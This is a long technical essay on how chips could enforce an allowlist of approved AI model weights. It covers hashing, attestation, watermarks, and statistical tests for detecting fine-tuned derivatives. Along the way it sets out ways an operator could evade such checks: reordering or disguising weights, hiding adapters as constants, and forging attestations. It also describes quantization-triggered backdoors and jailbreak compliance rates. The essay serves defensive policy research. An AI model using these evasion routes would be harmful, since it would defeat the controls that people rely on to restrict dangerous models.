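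Rounding does cause trouble with scaling. The usual way to remove scaling differences, which *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) applies to ReLU networks, is to divide each unit's incoming weights by their overall length and multiply its outgoing weights by the same amount. This would work exactly without rounding, but whoever rescaled the model also rounded the weights when saving them, so the standardised weights come out slightly different and the hash doesn't match. Rounding more coarsely before hashing isn't enough to fix this, because some weights will lie right next to a rounding boundary. If one weight in a million does, a model with 7 billion weights has 7,000 of them, and a single one landing on the wrong side changes the hash. Invertible matrices cause the same problem.

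The best evidence that canonical forms can defeat deliberate disguise comes from image-recognition networks. In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied networks disguised by reordering and rescaling units and adding dummy units that had no effect on the output. In every test, they restored a standard layout in which the owner's identifying marks were readable again. But their method does not carry changes through attention or layer normalisation, which language models use throughout. Also, no list of symmetries is complete, because some equivalences depend on the particular values of the weights, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out.

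An incomplete canonical form is still fairly safe to use, because a missed symmetry leads only to a false reject as long as each step of the conversion preserves the function. But the benefit of using a canonical form is small. Someone whose reordered copy fails the check can usually download the original again. The harmless files that people most want to run are quantized or fine-tuned, and a canonical form doesn't help with those because their numbers have been changed, not just rearranged.

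### Data hidden in the ordering

Specifying the order of a model's units can take millions of bits, so the order can also store millions of bits. In September 2026 Wood and Stringer showed that someone can use this to hide data in a working model. They calculated that the ordering of Mistral 7B can hold about 714 kilobytes, hid an animated image of 703,718 bytes in it, and recovered the image perfectly. The most likely next token from the model containing the image matched the original's 98.7% of the time, the same rate as for randomly reordered copies. The ordering of gpt-oss-20b can hold about 2.8 megabytes.

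Data hidden in a model file does nothing until a separate program extracts it, but malicious software could be hidden this way in a file that passes every test of the model's behaviour. An authority that accepted any functionally equivalent file would approve it, while one that required the file's hash to match the original's would reject it.

If the check hashes the canonical, sorted version of a model but the system then loads the file as submitted, it also loads any data hidden in the file. Wood and Stringer found that randomly reordering the units destroys such data. Loading the sorted version should also destroy it, because the sorted order depends only on the values of the weights.

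### Small edits with large effects

Although two files can differ at almost every position and behave the same, a very small difference can also change a model's behavior, in the most extreme cases a difference in a single weight. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting a few of the 7 billion weights in the open model OLMo-7B to zero raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9.59 to 42,024. Zeroing weights that earlier researchers had identified caused a similar collapse in four other models. In five further models, zeroing the largest weights had no measurable effect, so size alone doesn't show which weights are critical.

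For an allowlist, a small edit that makes a model more capable is a bigger concern than one that breaks it, because a broken model isn't dangerous. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes improving the mathematics of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 after training all 7.6 billion weights. The 13-number training probably drew out ability the model already had, as 26 bytes can hold very little mathematics. The 13 numbers control fixed patterns of change spread across the model's matrices, so adding these changes to the weights can slightly alter a great many stored numbers.

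Which weights change can matter more than the size of the change. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) compared updates of similar size during training on mathematics problems. Updates to randomly chosen weights left the models' predictions almost unchanged, while updates to carefully selected weights had a clear effect.

Kaya's study provides the cleanest comparison because it holds the size of the change fixed. It compares rounding a model's weights to 4 bits with moving them the same distance in random directions. The ordinary 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals), compared with 45.0% for the original. The random changes shifted the rate by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the direction of the real rounding error reversed the estimated effect. In a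 different test, 24.2% of replies from the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B were judged harmful, compared with 18.0% for the original. A third model showed no significant change in either test, and another popular 4-bit format affected neither Llama nor Qwen2.5. These were small models, but the results are a problem for any rule that admits all 4-bit copies of an approved model, because the authority would have to test each format on each model.

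Someone can also cause such a shift on purpose. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) built translation models that never confused friendly and hostile forces in tests at full precision, but swapped the two in up to 85% of cases once quantized. An authority that tested only the full-precision file would have approved them. The hash of a quantized file doesn't show which full-precision file it came from, because rounding can turn many different full-precision files into the same quantized one. The safest course is to test the exact file that the chip will run. If users need 4-bit copies, the authority or the developer could make them, test them and add their hashes to the list.

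### Robust and fragile marks

An authority could look for an identifying mark in the model instead of comparing whole files. Developers can plant a mark, or an examiner can use some natural feature of the model's weights or answers. Marks may be robust, meaning they survive changes to the model, or fragile, meaning they break when someone changes it.

Most research has aimed for robustness, because developers want to prove that a stolen or relabelled model is theirs. Fernandez and colleagues recovered their mark completely after fine-tuning the model, and again after pruning half of its weights. They acknowledge that someone who knows the method can erase the mark with no downside by rearranging the weights again. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, report a mark that survives rearrangement as well as fine-tuning, pruning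 and quantization, in versions of Llama 3, Phi-3 and Gemma. Natural features also vary in robustness, and some lineage tests fail if someone has only reordered the hidden units.

This robustness makes the mark useless for telling an approved model from its fine-tuned derivatives. Suppose a developer puts a robust mark in a model, the authority approves the model, and someone fine-tunes it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A chip that checks for the mark finds it in both models and runs both, and making the mark more robust makes this more certain.

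A fragile mark has the opposite strengths. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024) requires, roughly, that the mark leave the model's performance intact (fidelity), be readable in the untouched model (retrievability), and break when someone modifies the model (inherent fragility). A file's hash works like a perfectly fragile mark, although it sits outside the model. An examiner who can't read the file can use a set of test questions instead. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) adjusts test inputs until the model's answers to them are sensitive to slight changes in its weights. But a broken fragile mark gives no evidence of where the model came from, so a fine-tuned copy of an approved model fails the check in the same way as an unrelated model.

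An authority that wants to admit exact copies and trace descendants therefore needs both fragile and robust marks. *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (2024) recommends this combination, with robust marks for long-term tracking and fragile ones for detecting tampering.

A mark that survived harmless changes and broke under harmful ones would be better still. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) mentions semi-fragile marks, which are meant to tolerate some changes but not others. For an allowlist, it is hard to choose which changes the mark should tolerate. The size of a change isn't enough to decide this, since a tiny adapter can do more harm than rounding every weight to 4 bits.

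## Making the chip refuse everything except the approved file

An exact match is the easiest of these rules to enforce, because the chip only has to hash the file and look up the result. The difficulty is that the machine's owner may want to defeat the check, and a chip that has checked the right file can still end up running something else.

A complete procedure has six steps:

1. The authority signs the approved file, or a list of approved hashes.
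2. The chip starts up with firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) that nobody has altered.
3. The firmware hashes the weights as they load.
4. The firmware compares the hash with the list and stops if there is no match.
5. The chip attests the result by signing a statement of what it has loaded.
6. A remote server checks the statement and sends the key that decrypts the weights only if everything matches.

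Engineers already use versions of most of these steps, mainly to protect developers' secret weights and customers' private data.

### Signing the model

Besides its weights, a released model includes a configuration file and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model takes as input. Changing either can alter the model's behaviour, so NVIDIA signs the whole bundle of files just before publishing a model on NGC, its online catalogue of AI software. A manifest lists each file with its hash, and one signature covers everything. Anyone can verify the bundle with NVIDIA's public certificate and open-source tools.

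The same signing format accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can make, so a valid signature alone can't be enough for a model to pass the check. The chip needs to hold the authority's public key in storage that the owner cannot change.

The authority's test results also need to identify the tested file by its hash. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) point out that developers rarely use cryptography to tie claims about a model's training or security scans to the model's files. If a test report gives only the name "Kimi K3.1 Pro", someone could attach it to a file that nobody tested. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that would check such evidence before letting weights, adapters or other components into a trusted system.

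### Starting with trusted firmware

The owner could defeat the check by replacing the software that performs it. Secure boot guards against this by having the chip verify a signature on its firmware and operating system at start-up and refuse to run any version that lacks approval. Baker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor usually gives this approval. An authority that distrusts the vendor might be able to take over this role by revoking the vendor's keys.

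An owner might instead reinstall an old version of the firmware that has a genuine signature and a known flaw. Roll-back protection prevents this by blocking earlier versions after an update. Scher and Thiergart think NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has such protection, but that it probably isn't secure enough to police a treaty. Owners can often switch secure boot off, too. An update could remove that option, though Baker and colleagues note that vendors' earlier attempts to do so had exploitable flaws.

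The list needs the same protection as the firmware. If the authority removes a model after discovering that it is more dangerous than the tests suggested, a chip that its owner keeps offline will still accept the model, because the old list still has a valid signature. An expiry date on each list would solve this problem, but a chip would then stop working whenever the authority failed to deliver a new list on time.

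### Hashing the weights as they load

Hashing a large model takes a noticeable amount of time. At 2 gigabytes per second, a one-terabyte model would take 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. Splitting the file across eight streams, each running at that speed, would cut the time to about 63 seconds, provided that the storage can supply 16 gigabytes per second. A 4-bit copy of Kimi K3, at about 1.4 terabytes, would take 700 seconds in one stream or 88 in eight. The delay would hardly matter to a data centre that loads a model once and runs it for weeks, but it would matter more to a service that switches models all day.

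An ordinary hash works through a file from start to finish, so eight streams can't share the job. The developer has to divide the file into pieces p₁ to p₈, hash each one, and then hash the list of results:

h = H(H(p₁), H(p₂), …, H(p₈))

Changing any bit of any piece changes h. This also suits models too big for one chip, since each chip can check just the pieces it loads. But every chip then depends on the others to do the same. Baker and colleagues consider an operator who mixes compliant chips with noncompliant ones. They suggest that compliant chips request a signed certificate from their neighbours showing that they run the required software.

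*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing the weights on the GPU, because a machine's main processor could become a bottleneck for models of more than 100 gigabytes. For an allowlist, the GPU is also a better place to hash because, if the main processor does it, the owner has a chance to swap the weights on their way to the GPU. But software that runs models commonly splits or converts the weights while loading them, so the authority would have to list hashes for the final layout or put the conversion inside the trusted firmware.

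### Attesting the result and releasing a key

The best recent example of the last two steps is the Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE published in September 2026. It is for developers who want to run secret weights on a customer's machines. The customer receives the weights in encrypted form, along with a manifest that identifies them and lists the software that may run them. The manifest specifies each permitted version of the software by a measurement, which is essentially a hash of the software's state. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the server that hands out keys, both sign it. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the exchange in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*:

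1. The customer's machine asks for access, and the key server replies with a fresh challenge that works only once.
2. The machine returns signed evidence that includes the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary public key. If the policy requires a GPU, the evidence covers that too.
3. The server checks the signatures, looks for revoked certificates, and compares the measurement with those in the manifest.
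4. If everything matches, the server encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the temporary key can read it.
5. The machine has to renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the software must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

The single-use challenge stops someone from replaying old evidence, and the temporary key should stop them from using another machine's evidence to get a key they can read.

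OPAQUE's public demonstration tests much less than this. It submits an approved measurement and receives a key, then submits an altered one and is refused. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the whole demonstration runs in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. It loads no model and uses no secure hardware. The standard's 91 conformance checks also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the decision logic works, but it provides no evidence about the hardware. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors.

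Even on real hardware, attestation can mislead the party relying on it. Siddique warns that an approved measurement identifies software without establishing that it is safe. If the approved software can export the weights, it can still do so after passing the check. Attestation may also fail to show which machine is at the other end of a network connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding attestation evidence to a connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting it to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

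The bigger limitation is that withholding a key doesn't help with open-weight models, which people already have unencrypted. For those models, the authority can withhold only the use of the chip itself, so it would need something like an operating licence, a signed permission that each chip must renew to keep working. Scher and Thiergart think firmware updates might add such licences to current chips within one to three years, but consider the licences very unlikely to be secure against a state.

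### Weights that change after the check

A hash taken at load time verifies the weights only at that moment. In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, reported that someone who compromises the surrounding system can change a model after it has passed its checks. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the report's description of an "integrity gap" between the file the system verified and the model producing answers. Weights, adapters and system prompts are exposed once they are in memory. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, lists the components that control a running model, including firmware, memory controllers and management processors, and identifies the host machine as the easiest target. A subtle change could, for example, make a coding model favour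 an insecure pattern.

Eclypsium had in mind an intruder who attacks an unsuspecting operator. An allowlist meant to restrain the operator is harder to enforce, because the operator already has the control over the host that an intruder would have to gain.

The firmware could repeat the check while the model runs. Hashing the whole terabyte takes 63 seconds, so doing it every hour would take up less than 2% of the time. But an owner who knew the schedule could restore the approved weights just before each check, so the timing would have to be unpredictable. Checking random pieces more often would take less time. If a change affects 1% of the pieces, 300 random checks will catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That should work well against an adapter merged into every layer, but it would probably miss an edit to a single weight, which affects only one piece out of perhaps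 a million.

A more thorough method is to verify the weights every time the chip reads them. *Tessera* (2026), a design for AI chips in small devices, keeps the weights encrypted in memory. Encryption doesn't protect data against alteration, so in the current design someone who can write to that memory can still corrupt the weights undetected. *Tessera* sketches a solution in which a tree of hashes covers the weights, with the top-level hash stored inside a secure part of the chip. Any mismatch would halt the transfer before the altered weights reached the processor. But a language model reads a large share of its weights for every token it produces, so the hashing would have to keep pace with the chip's memory, which is far faster than a disk.

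Continuous checks on the surrounding software are more developed. *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, sets out evidence for three layers: the hardware platform, the software image, and the state of the system while it runs. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that the runtime layer concerns whether the running system still matches the one that passed verification. The draft covers GPUs and similar chips only in an informative section, so it doesn't yet offer a standard for checking weights in a GPU's memory.

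### Adapters and weights disguised as data

An owner can change a model's behavior without altering the approved weights by loading the approved file, which passes the check, and then loading a LoRA adapter alongside it. To prevent this, the chip would have to require separate approval for the adapter, as Tan and colleagues' gate does.

The chip can refuse an adapter as long as it can recognise one. The 13 trained numbers that improved Qwen2.5's mathematics take up 26 bytes, about as much as a short sentence. They would fit in a configuration file, or in the program that runs the model, where they would look like any other constants.

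Large sets of weights can also pass as something else, because the chip has no inherent way to tell weights from other data. A basic layer of a network computes

y = Wx

where W holds the weights and x the input. The chip receives two arrays of numbers and multiplies them. The same operation occurs in weather forecasting and engineering simulations, where W might describe how air moves between the cells of a grid. An operator could therefore declare a simulation, supply a forbidden model as its data, and never present any weights for checking.

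Baker and colleagues warn that a system can't assume its inputs and outputs are what they seem, since someone could encode a model in harmless-looking data. In their proposed scheme, the operator declares which parts of memory hold weights, and trusted system software tests the declaration by analysing the code and how data moves through the chips. They list this as an unsolved research problem when the operator is deliberately hiding something.

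### A list of permitted code

Restricting the code is more reliable. If the chip runs only programs that the authority has examined, the authority can require those programs to read weights only from memory that the firmware has hashed, and to accept only text as input. Users then can't load an adapter or run a model disguised as a simulation. An allowlist of weights therefore also requires an allowlist of code.

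Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which an international authority would certify operations as specific as running the Llama 70B model on one type of NVIDIA server. The authority would issue the exact GPU code for each operation, and the chips would run only that certified code.

This would place a heavy burden on everyone who uses the chips for other work. Fifty approved models on ten types of server at three levels of precision would require certifying up to 1,500 combinations, and engineers constantly revise this kind of code to fix bugs and make it faster. Scientists also write their own GPU programs, and the authority couldn't satisfy them by approving a general program for multiplying matrices, because that program would also run a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart mention a more flexible option, where a verifier approves each job separately, but the verifier might need extensive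 access to the operator's algorithms. A strict code list seems workable for a data centre that serves a few models to many customers, but it is hard to imagine one working in a university.

### Stopping training on the chip

An authority could try to prevent fine-tuning instead of checking for its results. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of several mechanisms and estimated how long each would take to develop. The table's last column describes how each would affect someone fine-tuning a model on a few chips.

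| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time | Effect on a small fine-tuning job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only approved code | Medium | 2–5 years | Blocks it, unless the authority has approved code for training |
| Block backpropagation | Low | 2–15 years | Blocks the usual training methods only |
| Watch memory for changing weights | Medium | Under 3 years | Might detect it, but could miss a separate adapter |
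| Build chips suited only to running models | Medium | 1–4 years | Makes it slower or harder |
| Keep chips in small groups with slow links between them | High | 1–2 years | None |

The most feasible mechanism in the table doesn't help here because it is designed to stop large training runs. Chips training a frontier model must continually exchange corrections to the weights with thousands of others, while chips answering questions only have to send out text. Slow links between groups of, for example, 128 chips therefore obstruct large-scale training with little effect on ordinary use. But a fine-tuning job can fit inside one group. At 100 gigabytes of memory per chip, a group could hold 12.8 terabytes, about nine times the size of Kimi K3's 4-bit weights, which leaves plenty of room to train an adapter. A rule against training on more than 16 GPUs at once, another of Scher and Thiergart's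 examples, would also permit fine-tuning of smaller models.

Monitoring total computing power also misses small fine-tuning runs. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips for multiple months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. Even 2,000 chips running for 60 days use 2.88 million GPU-hours. The fine-tuning attacks on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models took 34 GPU-hours each, about 1/85,000 as much.

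Blocking backpropagation would in principle catch small jobs as well. Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how each weight should change. The software runs the model forwards, measures the error in the output, and then works backwards through the layers. For the layer y = Wx, suppose g records how the error depends on each number in y. The software computes two things:

Wᵀg and gxᵀ

The first, in which Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, goes to the preceding layer so that the process can continue. The second gives the correction to W. Because both are matrix multiplications, like Wx, Scher and Thiergart say it may be impossible for a chip to isolate and prohibit them. They say that doing so would probably require replacing the AI software stack with approved libraries and preventing developers from writing code outside them. An authority that did this would already have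 most of a code allowlist.

A perfect block on backpropagation would still leave other ways to train. One is to change a weight slightly, run the model forwards, and see whether the error goes up or down. If L(w) is the error when a weight has the value w, and e is a small step, then the slope is approximately

[L(w + e) − L(w − e)] / 2e

For example, let L(w) = (w − 3)², with w = 1 and e = 0.1. The errors at w + e and w − e are 3.61 and 4.41, so the slope is −0.8 ÷ 0.2 = −4, and increasing w will reduce the error. This calculation only runs the model forwards, so on the chip it looks like the model answering questions. With billions of weights, the approach usually needs far more runs than backpropagation, but an adapter with 13 numbers needs only two runs for each number, or 26 per update.

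These methods still have to change some numbers between runs, so a chip that fixed both the weights and the code would stop them. Watching memory for changes might also detect them, although Scher and Thiergart admit it is unclear how to implement this or how reliable it would be. A monitor that watched only the approved weights would miss training that changed only an adapter.

### How far the hardware can be trusted

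Everything so far assumes that the chip's security features work. Baker and colleagues give six reasons for doubt:

| Challenge | Why it weakens the check |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated the hardware protections of leading companies |
| Poor security practices | Companies rarely have leading outside experts attack their designs, and the main AI chips lack a region reserved for security functions |
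| Performance against security | Stronger protection can slow a chip down or delay its release |
| Untrusted suppliers | The chip's designer or manufacturer could build in a hidden weakness |
| Untrusted surroundings | The owner may control the building, the wiring and the other software |
| Difficulty of repair | Firmware updates can't fix most flaws in the hardware itself |

The last of these could be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. More encouragingly, they report that publicly known methods for bypassing the iPhone's secure boot now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update. But Apple has had a long time to improve its design, and few of its customers are trying to break it.

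Confidential computing, which uses trusted execution environments to protect data from a machine's operator, has a discouraging recent record. In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to inspect the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations on fully updated machines. An attacker with those keys could run AI workloads without the protections of NVIDIA's GPUs.

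More attacks followed in 2026. Fabricked, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April, needs only software. Tom's Hardware reports that it lets a malicious cloud host read and write the protected memory of virtual machines on AMD servers, and forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate. In September, *Mior* (2026) described a new way to corrupt the same part of AMD's hardware, with much the same result. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a small circuit board that makes some writes to memory disappear. The processor then reads old data as if it were current, because the encryption can't reveal whether data is out of date. Installing the board takes minutes, and the researchers used it to forge attestations on Intel systems. *SKYFALL* describes another flaw, which leaks data from AMD's confidential virtual machines.

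Forged attestations and stolen keys are the most damaging of these results for an allowlist. A remote server that receives a forged report would release the key as if the report were genuine. Pogorelec similarly points out that a valid signature on the Weight Custody Manifest looks the same whether the signing key is still in the chip or an attacker has copied it.

These attacks target main processors and their memory, so none of them defeats a check in the GPU's own firmware. That is only weak reassurance, however. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University (2026) examined NVIDIA's confidential computing and found that proprietary components and undocumented functions make its security claims hard to verify.

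Confidential computing also relies partly on the operator, while an allowlist meant to restrict the operator can't rely on the operator at all. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chipmakers gave up resistance to physical attack to keep confidential computing fast. Customers therefore have to trust the cloud provider to guard the machines. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise relies on the platform operator to launch the system correctly, even though it denies the operator access to unencrypted weights.

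Inspectors could fill some of that role. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. They rate the feasibility of seals and cameras that reveal tampering as high, and that of chips that disable themselves when tampered with as medium. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry, government and civil society, who ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights among their top ten priorities. To help with models that are already public, such a module would need to prevent misuse as well as theft. For now, a check in the chip would probably work against companies that mostly obey the law, and might work against a more determined owner in an inspected data centre. It is unlikely to stop a skilled owner working in private.

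### Chips outside the scheme

Even with a flawless check, someone can fine-tune an approved model on an unrestricted machine and copy the result anywhere, so every chip capable of running it has to enforce the list. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Suppose the world had only 4 million suitable chips, each with 100 gigabytes of memory, and 99% of them enforced the list. The other 40,000 could still run 2,000 4-bit copies of Kimi K3 at once, using 20 chips per copy. Each copy would fit on 14 chips, and the other six would provide some working memory.

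Whether that counts as failure depends on the harm. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon needs one copy of a model for a few hours. A large campaign of automated cyberattacks might need thousands of copies running for weeks, and restricting most of the world's chips would make it slower and more expensive. The forum post that proposed certificates for GPUs focused mainly on cyberattacks, so partial coverage would be more useful for its purpose than for preventing biological weapons.

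Coverage would probably improve slowly. Factories could build the check into new chips, provided that the authority could monitor every factory. Existing chips would need either extra hardware or a firmware update, which a hostile owner wouldn't install. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one kind of separate secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but someone would still have to find those chips. Similarly, Baker and colleagues say that chips that refuse forbidden work would give full assurance only after investigators had found the factories and perhaps the older clusters.

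### Chips with the model built in

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways to tie weights to hardware. The mildest is to encrypt the weights so that only an authorised chip can decrypt them. A stricter method uses tiny physical differences between chips as a fingerprint, so that the weights work properly only on one particular chip. The most extreme is to build the weights permanently into the chip's transistors. The owner then can't overwrite them with a fine-tuned version, and this could remove the need for a check at load time because nothing is loaded.

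With such a chip, the authority would enforce the allowlist by checking how the chip is made rather than what software it runs. It would approve the design once, inspect the factory, and never need to send the chip a new list. But because the weights are permanent, nobody could correct them if testers later found that the model was more dangerous than they had thought. A chip that took a year to design and manufacture would also contain an old model by the time it went on sale.

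Fixed weights also don't guarantee fixed behaviour. A chip that runs a language model needs some writable memory for the conversation in progress. If its designers also provide memory for an adapter and circuits to add the adapter's output to the model's, the owner can change the model's behaviour without altering the hardware. Designers have a commercial reason to include this feature, because customers who can't fine-tune a model may prefer an ordinary GPU. Adapters are small, so they would need little extra memory. An authority would have to examine each design for such a feature and either forbid it or require the chip to check adapters against an allowlist.

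## Recognising a derivative from its weights

A chip that compares hashes refuses the hospital's fine-tuned model the same way it refuses an unknown model. The authority may then want to know what the refused model was made from, because its test results for an approved model still give some information about models derived from it. The submitter may lie or be mistaken about where the weights came from, but a verifier who has the weights of both the refused model and the supposed original can check the claim.

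A derivative can be recognised from its weights because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and leaves much of their arrangement in place. If the seventeenth hidden unit in some layer of the parent responds to a certain pattern, the seventeenth unit in the same layer of the child probably responds to something similar. Two models trained from scratch start from different random numbers, and nothing in their training would make their seventeenth units alike.

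### An exact test

Zhu and colleagues built a statistical test on this idea. Its null hypothesis, meaning the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the two models began from separately drawn random weights. The simplest version goes as follows:

1. Measure how similar model A is to model B, for example by the distance between their weights.
2. Make a copy of A with its hidden units in a random order. The copy still computes the same function as A.
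3. Measure how similar the copy is to B.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get T copies, and count the number k that are at least as similar to B as A itself is.
5. Calculate the p-value, p = (k + 1) / (T + 1).

The p-value is the chance of a match at least this good if the models are independent. With 99 shuffled copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/100, which the verifier gets if A resembles B more than every copy does.

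The p-value is exact because hidden units have no natural order. Their starting weights are random, and the usual training methods apply the same rule to every unit, so training was just as likely to produce A with its units in any other order. If B is unrelated to A, A's actual order is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the 100 candidates when they are compared by their similarity to B. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, the actual order matches B much better than the shuffled orders do.

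Making thousands of copies of a large model is slow, so Zhu and colleagues also found a shortcut. In each layer, they pair every hidden unit of A with a similar unit of B, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the best overall fit. Then they calculate how closely the pairing follows the units' original numbering:

r = 1 − 6 Σd² / [h(h² − 1)]

Here h is the number of units, and d is the difference between the position numbers of two paired units. Suppose a layer has five units, of which the first three pair with their own counterparts and the last two are swapped. Then Σd² = 2 and r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For independent models, r should be close to zero. In Llama 2 7B, where each layer has 11,008 units, r typically differs from zero by only about 0.01 by chance, so even r = 0.1 would be overwhelming evidence of a connection. The verifier computes a p-value for each layer and combines them.

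Zhu and colleagues tried these tests on 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 2 7B. The tests identified all 69 pairs with a common origin among the 210 possible pairs. With the shortcut, the p-values were below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the computer's usual number format. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, or 37.5% as many as were used to train Llama 2. The shortcut also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, shares its origin with Llama 2 70B.

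The verifier can limit false alarms without trusting the person who supplied B. As long as A's developer trained A in the ordinary way, an independent B has only a 1% chance of producing a p-value of 1% or less, whatever the supplier did to B. But the test can miss a real derivative, because someone who fine-tunes A and then shuffles the hidden units gets a file that looks unrelated.

### Aligning the units first

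A second test by Zhu and colleagues detects related models even after their hidden units have been shuffled. Reordering the units in a gated layer without changing the layer's output apparently requires moving each unit's rows in the matrices G and U together. The verifier therefore runs the same text through both models and matches their hidden units twice, once using only the signals from G and once using only those from U. The two matchings agree if the models are related, but have no reason to agree if the models are independent, because each matching is then arbitrary.

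This test doesn't give an exact p-value, because nobody can list every way of rewriting a model without changing its function. In practice, its output behaved like one. It was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 independent pairs, as p-values should be, and was below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every related pair. Zhu and colleagues also took Vicuna, a chat model made from Llama 2, and retrained its gated layers from scratch, one at a time, to imitate the originals. The test still matched each retrained layer to Llama 2.

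The test can also compare models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers had supplied the smaller model's 28. An authority could use the test to examine a model assembled from parts of others.

### The centered residual signature

A different approach is to calculate something from the weights that shuffling and rescaling can't change. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, do this by multiplying matrices within each block of the network. For a gated layer, the product is

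M = DU

The multiplication cancels the effects of shuffling and rescaling, so the verifier doesn't need to align any units. M has one row and one column for each number that enters the block.

In the two-unit layer from the earlier example, the rows of U are (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the columns of D are (1, −2) and (4, 1), so M has the rows (6, 4) and (−3, 1).

The next step removes something that all trained models have in common. Each block in a transformer adds its output to its input, and training such blocks tends to concentrate M along its diagonal, whoever does the training. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the average of the diagonal entries:

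R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

The trace, tr(M), is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the example the trace is 7 and d is 2, so the verifier subtracts 3.5 from each diagonal entry, which gives R the rows (2.5, 4) and (−3, −2.5).

Now suppose that fine-tuning changes the second row of U from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The same steps give a new R with the rows (2, 8) and (−3, −2). The verifier compares the two versions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are proportional and near 0 if they have nothing in common. To get it, multiply matching entries, add the results, and divide by the lengths of the two lists of numbers:

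(2.5 × 2 + 4 × 8 + 3 × 3 + 2.5 × 2) / (√37.5 × √81) = 51/55.1 ≈ 0.93

The score for two models is the average of this number over all their blocks, which are first matched automatically. The verifier scores the approved model against others known to be unrelated to it and uses the highest of those scores as the threshold for identifying a derivative.

In an experiment on small language models, removing the trace reduced the average similarity score between independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015, although the scores separated related from unrelated models perfectly with or without this step. A test that used only the concentration along the diagonal did worse than guessing, because independently trained models also have this concentration.

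Thakur and Khoury trained small language models with about 30 million weights and made derivatives of them. The lowest score for any derivative was 0.855, for a model with 70% of its weights pruned. Quantized copies and models with a merged LoRA adapter scored at least 0.996. The highest score for an unrelated model was 0.004, so the scores separated derivatives from unrelated models perfectly, as they also did on a set of even smaller networks. Among public models, the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.995 against the base model, CodeLlama scored 0.336 after extensive further training, and seven independently trained models of the same shape all scored below 0.001.

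Simpler scores did as well until Thakur and Khoury disguised the derivatives. Comparing weights position by position perfectly separated undisguised derivatives from unrelated models. But when the researchers shuffled the hidden units of fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, this score fell by 0.93 to 0.99, on a scale with a maximum of 1, while the centered score changed by less than a ten-millionth. In tests on the tiny networks, another simple measure ranked every unrelated pair as closer than every related pair once the derivatives were strongly rescaled.

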